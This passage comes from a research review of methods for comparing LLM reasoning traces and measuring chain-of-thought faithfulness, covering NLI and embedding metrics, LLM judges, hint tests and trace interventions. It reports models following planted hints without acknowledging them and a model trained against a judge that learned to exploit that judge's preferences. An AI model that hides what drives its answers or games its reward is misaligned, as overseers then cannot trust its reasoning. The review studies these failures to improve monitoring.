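| Two-way test, classifier | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

McCabe and colleagues conclude that the two-way test matches the annotator best by most measures. They are right, but the margins are often small. When the answers had several meanings, embeddings had the highest FMI. With a radius of 0.05, they also scored higher than the classifier on NMI and nearly equalled the LLM. The classifier clearly led in pair agreement only when all the answers meant the same, and even there it separated 11 percent of the equivalent pairs, compared with 20 percent for the LLM.

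Embeddings need a well-chosen radius, since their NMI fell to 0.27 at the widest setting. The questions may also have suited embeddings, because different answers usually named different things, and Rizwan and colleagues found that encoders handle a changed name much better than a changed relation. This test therefore gives little reason to expect embeddings to separate A from B.

### Is the two-way test too strict?

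Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, argue that the two-way test separates answers that any reader would accept as the same. In the first of their three examples, one answer says that mitochondria produce energy for the cells, and the other says that they provide energy to cells in the body. In the second, two accounts of heating ice mention melting and boiling in a different order. In the third, two descriptions of mammals differ partly because one adds "like humans and dogs". The classifier rejected all three pairs, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.89 to 0.97.

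Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case. Asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The test put these answers in separate groups, although the extra precision probably didn't matter to the person asking.

Grewal and colleagues replace semantic entropy's groups with the average cosine similarity between answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Google searches, their measure accepted 78 percent of the right answers at its best threshold, compared with 65 percent for semantic entropy. It also accepted 26 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 17 percent. Subtracting the rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers gives their measure an advantage of 3 to 7 percentage points across the three models they tested. They counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, the kind of rule that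 mislabelled many answers in *The Illusion of Progress*.

The examples show that the test can be too strict, but they don't show that cosine similarity is better, because none of the three pairs contains a contradiction. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) created contradictory pairs by having a language model change only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for instance naming Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. A general-purpose encoder gave these pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91, within the range of Grewal's matching pairs, though the encoders differed.

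The NLI classifier failed another test by Hoche and colleagues. For each of 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest correct answer with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that also gave the year of publication. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29. They attribute this to the added detail, which prevents the short answer from entailing the long one, but that can't fully explain the low average. If the long answers had reliably entailed the short ones, that direction alone would have raised the average to about 0.50. The classifier must often have missed this entailment, perhaps because a bare name is unlike the sentences it was trained on.

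Hoche and colleagues propose comparing answers by factual equivalence, meaning whether they give the same fact in reply to the question. They trained an encoder on sets of two correct answers and one wrong answer to the same question. The encoder's average similarity was 0.80 for the short and long answers and 0.45 for the contradictory ones. Grouping answers with this encoder raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 model-dataset combinations.

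For a related uncertainty measure, the mean AUROC was 0.759 when the wrong answers used in training came from the same question and 0.705 when the contrasting answers came from other questions. This difference supports the explanation that encoders miss contradictions partly because ordinary training seldom penalizes them for it.

However, factual equivalence is the wrong standard for comparing arguments. The training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, so two traces that reach the same answer by different arguments should score high. A flip pair should score low simply because its answers differ. Neither score would show whether the argument had changed.

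### Scoring containment and contradiction separately

The two-way test is strict because it reduces several relations to a yes or a no. Keeping the labels from both directions distinguishes at least four cases:

| Labels | Relation between the texts | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| entailment both ways | equivalent | 2 |
| entailment one way, neutral the other | one contains the other and adds detail | 1.5 |
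| neutral both ways | different but compatible | 1 |
| contradiction both ways | incompatible | 0 |

The graded score comes from kernel language entropy, an uncertainty measure that McCabe and colleagues describe. It counts entailment as 1, neutrality as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, then adds the scores for the two directions. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would get 1.5 instead of failing. In Hoche's experiments, a version of this measure based on entailment probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy with the same classifier. For reasoning traces, it is better to report containment and contradiction separately, because omitting a detail is very different from reversing a claim.

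Two older methods for checking a single trace show what each kind of label contributes. The logical-inference scores that Golovneva and colleagues included in ROSCOE use only contradiction. If p(hᵢ, hⱼ) is the probability that steps i and j contradict each other, the trace's consistency with itself is

$$1 - \max_{j<i}\, p(h_i, h_j)$$

A single likely contradiction gives the whole trace a low score. A second score compares each step with the sentences of the problem in the same way.

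*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) added a test of whether a step's premises support its conclusion. A program splits each step into these parts and calculates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. It also checks whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or any earlier conclusion. The lowest-scoring step determines the trace's score.

Prasad and colleagues planted errors in correct deductive arguments and measured how well each method detected them. The table gives Somers' D, a correlation that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect detection.

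| Method | Invented claim | Negated claim |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| ROSCOE, step embeddings | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| ROSCOE, contradiction | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| ReCEval, support and contradiction | 0.89 | 0.88 |

ROUGE-2 did no better than chance. The contradiction scores detected most negations but missed most invented claims, because a claim can lack support without contradicting anything. Separate results for ReCEval's two scores on a smaller development set confirm this, with correlations for invented claims of 0.71 for the support score and 0.14 for the contradiction score.

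ROSCOE and ReCEval check a trace against itself and the problem, and ROUGE-2 compared the trace with the problem text, so these figures don't measure how well the methods compare two traces. Planted errors are also easier to detect than natural ones. On model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, ReCEval's correlation with the logical errors people had marked was only 0.25, though that was still better than ROUGE-2's 0.03. In Golovneva's tests, the contradiction scores did better than ROUGE-L on the same kind of problem (0.35 against 0.25) but slightly worse on a set of everyday inferences (0.53 against 0.56).

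### Mathematical and long traces

Entailment checks are especially weak on calculations. When Golovneva and colleagues planted errors in solutions to competition mathematics, the best correlation for ROSCOE's contradiction scores was 0.33, compared with 0.92 on deductive arguments. ROUGE-L reached 0.16 on the mathematics and 0.37 on the deductive arguments. ROSCOE's step embeddings reached 0.94 on the mathematics, but this doesn't show that embeddings detect wrong calculations, because each figure is a method's best result over several kinds of error, including repeated steps. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a calculator may handle arithmetic errors better than their own scores do.

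Entailment is also hard to define for mathematics. A mathematical truth can't be false, so in the strict sense every text entails it. Two correct solutions to the angle-bisector problem, one using Stewart's theorem and one using the law of cosines, would then entail each other, although Lee and colleagues count them as different approaches. NLI classifiers learn a looser sense of entailment from human labels, but it is unclear how much mathematics they should assume when classifying whether a statement follows from a step.

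Two long traces may agree on some claims and not on others, as Farquhar and colleagues note about long passages in general. Applying the two-way test to ten long traces as wholes would probably put each in its own group. With equal weights, the semantic entropy would then be ln 10, or about 2.30, whether the traces differed in one detail or in everything.

Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in biographies written by GPT-4 by splitting each text into single claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim could answer, GPT-4 answered them, and the program grouped the new answers with the original claim. Researchers could compare two reasoning traces similarly, by checking whether each trace entails, contradicts or leaves open each claim in the other.

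Checking every pair of steps within a long trace also produces more false alarms. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1 percent of consistent pairs, and that these errors are independent. A consistent ten-step trace has 45 pairs and a 36 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A 40-step trace has 780 pairs, so a false alarm is almost certain. Some contradictions in a long trace will also be real but harmless, because models often write down a mistake and then correct it. Even so, Prasad and colleagues found that distant steps matter, since comparing each conclusion only with the step before it lowered the correlation for negated claims from 0.90 to 0.79.

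### Stated claims and the cause of the answer

An argument can change without any two claims contradicting each other. In the Tsutomu Seki pair, one response suggests that a politician shares the name, and the other remarks that the claim doesn't fit what the model knows. Both could be true, so a careful checker would call them neutral, even though they lead to opposite answers. Checking claims one by one can also miss a change in which claim supports which. "The source is reliable, so the answer is 1930" and "The answer is 1930, so the source is reliable" are different arguments made from the same two claims.

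Entailment labels describe how stated claims relate to each other, not what caused the model's answer. In the Gemini failures, a checker could show that the final "yes" or "no" conflicts with the argument before it, but not why the model gave that answer.

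## Language models as judges of reasoning

An LLM judge reads both traces together and answers a question about them, such as whether they reach their answers for the same reasons. It can therefore detect changes in an argument that claim-by-claim entailment checks miss. Researchers can ask a judge almost anything by rewriting its prompt, so they need to check what its verdicts measure.

### Setting up a judge

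The judge's prompt has to define "same reasoning". Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort correct mathematics solutions by approach. They defined an approach by its mathematical tools, set-up and viewpoint, much as they had for their human annotators. In early trials with simpler prompts, the judge often separated solutions that used the same idea but differed in notation or included an extra check. Lee and colleagues therefore told the judge to ignore differences such as variable names, step order and level of detail, and to merge solutions when in doubt. The judge also had to summarize each group's core idea in a sentence or two, which human readers can check.

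A judge can label pairs of solutions or sort a whole set into groups. Labelling every pair among 64 solutions takes 2,016 judgments. Lee and colleagues instead had the judge sort up to eight solutions at a time, then sort one representative from each group. This takes nine calls for 64 solutions, but solutions wrongly merged in the first round stay merged.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used pairwise labels to group solutions. They measured variety with the Shannon index, which has the same formula as semantic entropy, with p(c) as the share of solutions in group c. Like entailment labels, pairwise labels can conflict. If the labels for three solutions conflict, one grouping rule might put all three together, for an index of 0, and another might set one apart, for an index of 0.64.

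The judge should also not know where the traces came from. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, had a judge compare a model's real trace with two anonymous reconstructions and pick the closer one, or declare a tie. They kept only cases in which the final answers behind the two reconstructions matched, so the judge couldn't use the answer as a shortcut. They also randomized the order of the candidates and scored each kind of reconstruction by its wins, W, losses, L, and ties, T:

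$$\text{preference rate} = \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{W + L + T}$$

Randomising the order of the candidates stops a judge's bias towards the first one from favouring one kind of reconstruction, but the bias still adds noise that pulls the preference rate towards 50 percent. Suppose a judge would choose one kind 70 percent of the time on content, but in 40 percent of cases it picks whichever candidate comes first. Those cases split evenly between the two kinds, and the preference rate falls to 62 percent (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50). Running every comparison in both orders shows how often the verdict depends on position.

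### What counts as a difference

Published prompts differ in which features of reasoning they tell the judge to consider. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a problem with 32 solutions and averaged three scores from 0 to 10: one for reasoning flow or step order, one for formulas and techniques, and one for overall approach or framing. Lee and colleagues exclude step order. Shen and colleagues include it, along with phrasing and notation, because they want to know whether a reconstruction resembles a particular model's way of reasoning.

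| Question for the judge | Step order | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Which solutions share an approach? (GPT-5.2) | ignored | ignored |
| How varied are these 32 solutions? (GPT-5.4) | counts | not mentioned |
| Which candidate is closer to the real trace? (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | counts | counts |

If a model learned only to present the same steps in different orders, its solutions could score as more varied under Chen's prompt but not under Lee's. Chen and colleagues' full training method received a variety score of 2.58, compared with 1.92 for a version without its main diversity component. Chen's prompt doesn't separate new methods from reordered steps, so we can't tell how much each contributed to that difference.

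Rahman and colleagues also used a judge to grade whether each trace supports its own answer. They call this faithfulness, but it doesn't measure whether the trace reflects what produced the answer. On mathematics problems, a Llama model's solutions were more varied than those of the Qwen models but supported their answers less often. When they counted only the solutions that supported their answers well, Llama's advantage in variety disappeared. A judge's finding that two traces contain different reasoning therefore doesn't imply that the reasoning in either is good.

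None of these prompts is suitable for flip pairs. In the example from the first section, traces A and B both weigh a document against memory and follow the more reliable source, but they differ on which source that is. By Lee and colleagues' definition, they use the same tools, set-up and viewpoint, so the judge might well group them together. Such a grouping would be reasonable for two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, but misleading for two traces with opposite conclusions. A study of flip pairs needs its own definition of similar reasoning. For example, two traces could count as similar only if they give the same reasons for the same conclusion.

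### Agreement with human labels

Lee and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.2, on the 80 pairs that people had labelled. They had developed the prompt on separate examples, so they hadn't tuned it to these labels. The judge agreed with the reference labels on 85.0 percent of the pairs (95 percent interval, roughly 76 to 91). On the 64 pairs where both annotators had given the same label, it disagreed with that label only twice. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also agreed with 85 percent of the reference labels but made different mistakes.

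| Judge | Errors on 64 clear pairs | Errors on 16 disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 5 |

The number of errors on disputed pairs can be calculated from the published percentages. Guessing would produce about eight errors, so GPT-5.2 showed no sign that it could settle the cases that divided human readers. The errors don't necessarily reflect a flaw in the model, because the reference label for a disputed pair is only the researchers' own decision.

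The judge's 85 percent measures agreement with the reference labels, while the 80 percent that Lee and colleagues describe as comparable measures agreement between the two annotators. On every disputed pair, one of the annotators had chosen the label that the researchers settled on, so the average annotator matched the reference labels on 72 of the 80 pairs, or 90 percent. The judge did slightly worse, although the annotators had an advantage because their own votes had helped to set the labels.

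An agreement rate also depends on how common each kind of pair is. About half the pairs in Lee and colleagues' set used different approaches. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15 percent of each kind, and only 10 of every 100 naturally occurring pairs use different approaches. On average, the judge will correctly label 8.5 of those 10 as different but also mislabel 13.5 of the other 90, so only 39 percent of its "different" verdicts will be right.

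The second judge was most useful for showing which conclusions depended on the choice of judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to count a small model's approaches before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning, then repeated the count with Claude. Both judges found fewer approaches after every kind of training, but they disagreed about which kind preserved the most. Among the four trained versions, the one rewarded for distinct equations had the most approaches according to GPT-5.2 (1.88) and the fewest according to Claude (1.71). The results therefore support the overall decline well, but they don't establish a ranking of the methods.

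### A judge as a training reward

Since the judge agreed fairly well with people, Lee and colleagues tried using one to train a model to vary its approaches. They replaced GPT-5.2 with a cheaper open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. The judge sorted the correct solutions to each problem, and each solution in a group of size n earned a bonus of

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

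on top of the reward for being correct. A group's bonuses add up to √n. Eight solutions in one group therefore earn 2.83 in total, while eight in four groups of two earn 5.66, so the model should benefit from using more approaches.

The table gives the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions, as counted by the judge used in training and by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

| Training | Qwen judge | GPT-5.2 judge |
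|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Reward for correct answers | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Reward for correct answers and variety | 1.66 | 1.43 |

With the variety bonus, measured diversity fell by 18 percent under the Qwen judge and by 38 percent under GPT-5.2. The model trained with the bonus thus used fewer approaches than one trained for correctness alone, by the held-out judge's count. Two other versions of the bonus gave similar results under GPT-5.2 (1.50 and 1.49).

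Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences, producing solutions that looked different only to that judge. Their evidence is that Qwen counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 before training and more afterwards. GPT-5.2's count also fell faster than Qwen's under ordinary training (22 percent compared with 16), but the two declines were much closer together.

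The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The bonus in the table did not raise even the Qwen judge's count above the result of ordinary training, and only one of the three versions of the bonus clearly did (1.79). The experiment also covers only one small model. Lee and colleagues had validated GPT-5.2 and Claude against human labels, but not Qwen, so the Qwen judge may have been less accurate from the start.

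A judge can be accurate enough for evaluation and still fail as a training target, because validation measures its errors only on the kinds of text in the validation set. For example, a judge might wrongly label 2 percent of same-approach pairs as different when the solutions use ordinary phrasing, but 60 percent when they use some unusual phrasing. If 10 percent of same-approach pairs have the unusual phrasing, the judge's overall error rate on these pairs is 7.8 percent. Training rewards whatever the judge counts as different, so the unusual phrasing spreads. Once 90 percent of the pairs have it, the overall error rate is about 54 percent.

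Researchers can cause a milder version of this problem without training anything. If they try many prompts for the judge and keep the one that agrees best with a small human-labelled set, part of that agreement will be due to luck. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using separate examples to write their prompt. For the same reason, anyone who trains a model on a judge's verdicts needs a different judge, or human readers, to evaluate the trained model.

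### Hint tests

Judges can also check whether a trace acknowledges something that influenced the answer. In a hint test, researchers plant a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the judge looks for a mention of the cue in its trace.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. Three others placed the answer in the question's metadata, described it as what the automatic grader expected, or presented it as the result of unauthorized access to the answer key. The sixth only reordered the options, and Young left it out of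 the main analysis because it adds no text that a trace could mention.

Young counted a case as influenced if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint but a different answer without it. The five text hints produced 10,276 such cases. They give researchers evidence about the cause of an answer that is independent of the trace, which a collection of natural traces lacks. The evidence is weaker for any single case because each question had only one run without a hint. Young set the sampling temperature to zero, but models reached through a commercial service can still vary between runs. Some answers may therefore have changed by chance, and in those cases a trace that doesn't credit the hint would be accurate.

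### One set of traces, three rates

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces to decide whether each one acknowledged the hint.

- Keyword matching searched for 38 patterns, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and found an acknowledgment in 74.4 percent of traces.
- A pipeline used the same patterns and sent the traces that matched none to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. Its rate was 82.6 percent.
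- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace by itself, and its rate was 69.7 percent.

The rates span 12.9 percentage points, the difference between the pipeline and Sonnet. The keyword figure is uncertain, since Young's separate results for each type of hint imply about 82 percent, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the span.

Results for individual models differed much more between the two methods. The pipeline found an acknowledgment in 98.9 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's influenced traces, the highest rate of the 12 models. Sonnet found one in 68.3 percent, the seventh highest. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with the pipeline and third with Sonnet. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.67 (95 percent interval, 0.16 to 0.90). The relative rankings were therefore stable only in a loose sense, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable across the two methods.

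### Kappa

Two methods can agree often just because both give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the methods' verdicts were unrelated, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two methods each find an acknowledgment in 90 of 100 traces and give the same verdict on 84. If their verdicts were independent, they would agree on 82 percent of traces (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each method instead found an acknowledgment in 50 traces, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 84 matching verdicts would give a kappa of 0.68.

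The table shows Young's results for the pipeline and Sonnet.

| Source of the hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

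The methods gave the same verdict most often for the stolen answer key, but kappa was higher for the automatic grader, where chance agreement was lower.

### Error or definition?

Young attributes the disagreement to different definitions. Keyword matching detects any mention of the hint, while Sonnet is prompted to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning in the trace depends on it. In one of Young's examples, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that B is indeed right. Keyword matching counts this as an acknowledgment because the trace mentions the hint, but Sonnet does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

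The counts for the professor hint support this explanation. In 883 cases only the pipeline found an acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Random errors would be unlikely to be so one-sided. Kappa can also be low because two methods have very different rates. With rates of 97.3 and 53.9 percent, the highest possible kappa is about 0.064, and the observed value was 0.060. So the pipeline also accepted almost every trace that Sonnet accepted, as we would expect if Sonnet used a stricter definition.

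Different definitions can't explain all the disagreements, however. According to *Lie to Me*, the panel received the same "load-bearing" prompt as Sonnet. The pipeline found no acknowledgment only when the keywords failed to match and the panel also voted no. Sonnet disagreed in 722 of these cases, about a quarter of all disagreements between the two methods, so the judges gave different answers to the same question.

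Some of the 722 may be errors by the panel, which saw only 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens) of the thinking text. The median length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, and the panel would have missed any acknowledgment outside the excerpt. Others may be errors by Sonnet. In one trace, the model chose the option "most consistent with the expected format", and Sonnet took this as a reference to the metadata, which is a generous reading. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which method was right more often.

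Researchers can settle a difference in definition by deciding what they want to know. Someone monitoring a model for outside influence may accept any mention of the professor, because that is enough to prompt a closer look. Someone who wants the trace to explain the answer needs the stricter test. Researchers also have to measure the judge's errors by having people apply the chosen definition to a sample of the traces.

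The same caution applies to comparisons between studies. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's pipeline gave a rate of 94.8 percent and Sonnet gave 74.8 percent, while Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39 percent in 2025. Their hints were less explicit than Young's, and they may have tested a different version of the model, so the judge is only one possible reason for their lower figure.

### Length, order and the judge's own output

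Judges may also respond to features that the prompt doesn't mention. Young cites Ye and colleagues, who catalogue 12 kinds of bias in LLM judges, some of which persist even in advanced models. Young expects position and length to matter less when a judge answers a yes-or-no question about a single trace than when it chooses between two texts. That is plausible, since a single trace has no other text before or after it.

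In such comparisons, a judge could mistake extra explanation in a longer trace for an extra argument. Researchers can test this by giving the judge the restated traces suggested earlier for similarity metrics and counting how often its verdict changes from "same" to "different".

Lee and colleagues' results are weak evidence that judges favour their own output. To find problems that allow several approaches, they had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 write candidate plans, and then had either model judge whether the plans were distinct. They compared the outcomes with human labels and published the precision and recall of each combination. These figures imply that the two judges accepted nearly the same number of problems when GPT-5.2 had written the plans, but that Claude accepted about 20 percent more than GPT-5.2 did when Claude had written them. Claude's precision on these plans was also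 lower than GPT-5.2's (0.87 compared with 0.93). One would expect this if Claude were too lenient towards its own plans, but the test was small and wasn't designed to measure such a bias.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the models under study. Shen and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge traces by DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiMo. In Lee and colleagues' reward experiment, a Qwen model judged another Qwen model, so some of the disagreement with GPT-5.2 could come from the shared family rather than the training.

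### Using a judge's verdict

Before relying on a judge to compare flip pairs, researchers need to test it on labelled flip pairs, because a judge that performs well on correct mathematics solutions may not perform well on these. The test set should include pairs that share most of their wording but argue differently, and pairs that make the same argument in different words. Removing the final answers helps, because the judge may otherwise just check whether they match. Researchers should report error rates separately for pairs with the same argument and pairs with different arguments, for the same reason that a similarity metric needs a positive control.

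The choice of text also affects the result. In *Lie to Me*, keyword matching found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking texts but in only 28.6 percent of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. Two researchers using the same judge and definition could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this model if one examined its thinking text and the other its final response.

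A judge's verdict can also change from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its default sampling settings, which normally involve some randomness. Repeating a sample of the verdicts, with paired traces presented in both orders, shows how stable they are. Using a second judge from another model family shows which conclusions still hold when the judge changes. Young recommends reporting the whole range, here 69.7 to 82.6 percent, along with the full prompts. Running Sonnet on all 10,276 traces added only $48.99 to the cost of the study.

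Even a judge that always agreed with careful readers would evaluate only the text. It would give the same verdict to two different computations that produced the same trace, just as a similarity metric would give them the same score. Hint tests provide some evidence about causes, but that evidence comes from how the answer changes when researchers add the hint, not from the judge. In the chemistry example, a judge can identify the analysis that the trace gives as the reason for choosing B, but researchers have to alter that analysis and run the model again to find out whether it affected the answer.

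## Interventions on the reasoning trace

Interventions test whether an answer depends on the content of its trace, rather than whether two traces look alike. In trace A from the first section, the model accepts the source as reliable and answers 1930. A researcher could change "reliable" to "not reliable", have the model continue from that point 100 times, and count the answers. If most are 1932, the answer depends on that sentence. If most are still 1930, the sentence may have had no influence, or the model may have noticed the edit and corrected it. The original and edited sentences are highly similar, but that similarity does not affect the result.

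An intervention doesn't show whether two unedited traces contain the same argument. Both traces in a flip pair might contain the same premises while the model relies on them in only one, so a researcher has to edit and test each trace separately.

### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues set the pattern in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They altered traces in four ways and checked the answers:

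- They cut the trace off early and had the model answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake into the reasoning.
- They reworded the trace without changing its meaning.
- They replaced the trace with filler text that had no content.

If a model gives the same answer after a third of its trace, the rest probably made no difference to that answer. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, that also suggests the answer didn't depend on that part of the trace. If rewording the trace changes the answer, the model was relying on something in the wording besides its ordinary meaning. If filler works as well as the real trace, the benefit may come from the extra computation that more tokens allow. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) describes the results as mixed because changing the trace only sometimes changed the answer.

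*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four of these tests to languages with different amounts of training text. On knowledge questions, inserted mistakes and paraphrase both pointed to higher faithfulness in languages with less training text, under all three formulas for scoring the change in the answer. With filler text, the trend was significant under only one formula.

Truncation makes a trace both shorter and less informative, so truncation experiments need a control for length. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer multiple-choice questions after each tenth of their own traces. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42 percent with no trace to 49–73 percent with the complete trace, depending on the model. They then replaced the traces with three other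 texts of equal length. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy relative to no trace across the five models and two benchmarks.

| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The original trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The original's tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

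Length and the general form of a reasoning trace therefore explain little of the benefit. The last row also shows a limitation of ROUGE-1, which ignores word order. A shuffled trace would score 1.00 against the original at the token level, but it loses most of the benefit. However, these results are for complete traces, which often state the answer near the end. A model that only copied that answer would also benefit from the original trace and benefit less from the shuffled one.

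### Testing the tests

Interventions need positive controls as much as similarity metrics do. Liu and colleagues made some by training versions of the model OLMo-3-7B-Think to have known faults. One learned from traces written in a fixed code, and another from traces for a different kind of task. A third received the correct answer in the prompt, which made its reasoning unnecessary.

They designed one score for each fault. Necessity compares the probability of the answer with and without a trace. Paraphrasability compares the original trace with a reworded one, and substantivity compares it with an irrelevant trace of equal length. All three have the same form. For necessity it is

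$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}}{-(\log p_{\text{with}} + \log p_{\text{without}})}$$

A value near 1 means that the answer is much less probable without the trace, and 0 means that the trace makes no difference. Liu and colleagues report that they could detect and distinguish the faults using the scores. This is better support than most intervention tests have, but the result for the third fault is less certain than for the other two because a model that finds the answer in its prompt may still read its own trace.

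The formula depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. A drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.30 gives a necessity of 0.84, and a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 gives 0.83. A reader who sees only the score can't tell whether removing the trace would usually change the answer or almost never would.

### Replacing one step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure how much the answer depends on each step. Their program works as follows:

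1. It takes a step and searches about 350,000 facts and sums, sorted by topic, for the group closest to that step.
2. From this group it picks the fact least similar to the step, and the model rewrites the fact in the step's style.
3. The rewritten fact replaces the step, and the model writes the rest of the trace again.
4. The program calculates how far the probability of the original answer has fallen.

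If r is the original trace, r⁽ⁱ⁾ the trace with step i replaced, q the question and a the original answer, the score is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

A score of s means that the edit made the original answer eˢ times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues also compute a fixed version of the score, which keeps all the later steps as they were, and a truncated version, which deletes the step and everything after it. The table shows average scores for models they fine-tuned only to give correct answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

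| Model and benchmark | Rest regenerated | Rest fixed | Rest deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

For Mistral, replacing a step made the original answer about 3.2 times less likely on the mathematics problems, but only 1.07 times less likely on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. Keeping the later steps unchanged can hide a step's influence on the answer, because the model can still get the answer from a final step that contains the right calculation. Regenerating the later steps can also hide it, because the model may correct for the replaced step. On a third benchmark, SVAMP, Mistral scored 2.05 with the later steps unchanged and only 1.04 with them regenerated, as expected if the model corrected for the replacement.

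In one of the printed examples, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play a fast kind of dance music at a funeral. It wrote four reasoning steps, and all four scored zero. These scores show only that no single step was indispensable, because a model could rebuild any one missing step from the question, which describes the music as dance music and funerals as sombre. They don't establish that the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning, though Swaroop and colleagues take them as a sign that it had.

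LIFT is meant to train models to depend more on their reasoning steps. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces in which an edit had disrupted the answer, and scores rose on every benchmark. The training text continues from a wrong step, so scores may have risen partly because the models learned to follow planted errors instead of correcting them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores also rose for the truncated version, which contains no planted error. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50 to 41 percent, a larger drop than their error margins allow for.

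### Consistency and influence

A trace can influence an answer without supporting it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) therefore sets two conditions, consistency and causal influence. A text's stance is the answer it supports. An output is consistent if its reasoning, any explanation and its final answer share a stance, or if the later text identifies the flaw that justifies a change of stance. The reasoning has causal influence if inserting a contrary argument changes the stance of the model's new reasoning or of its answer.

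If o is the original output and o′ the output after the insertion, the score is

$$RF = \chi(o)\,\chi(o')\,\kappa(o, o')$$

where χ is 1 for a consistent output and κ is 1 if there was causal influence. Both outputs must be consistent, so a single failure makes the score 0.

Han and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a specific wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems in seven fields. They placed each argument at the start of the tested model's thinking text and let the model continue. They also used o3 to extract the stances, and its labels closely matched human labels (F1 of 0.952).

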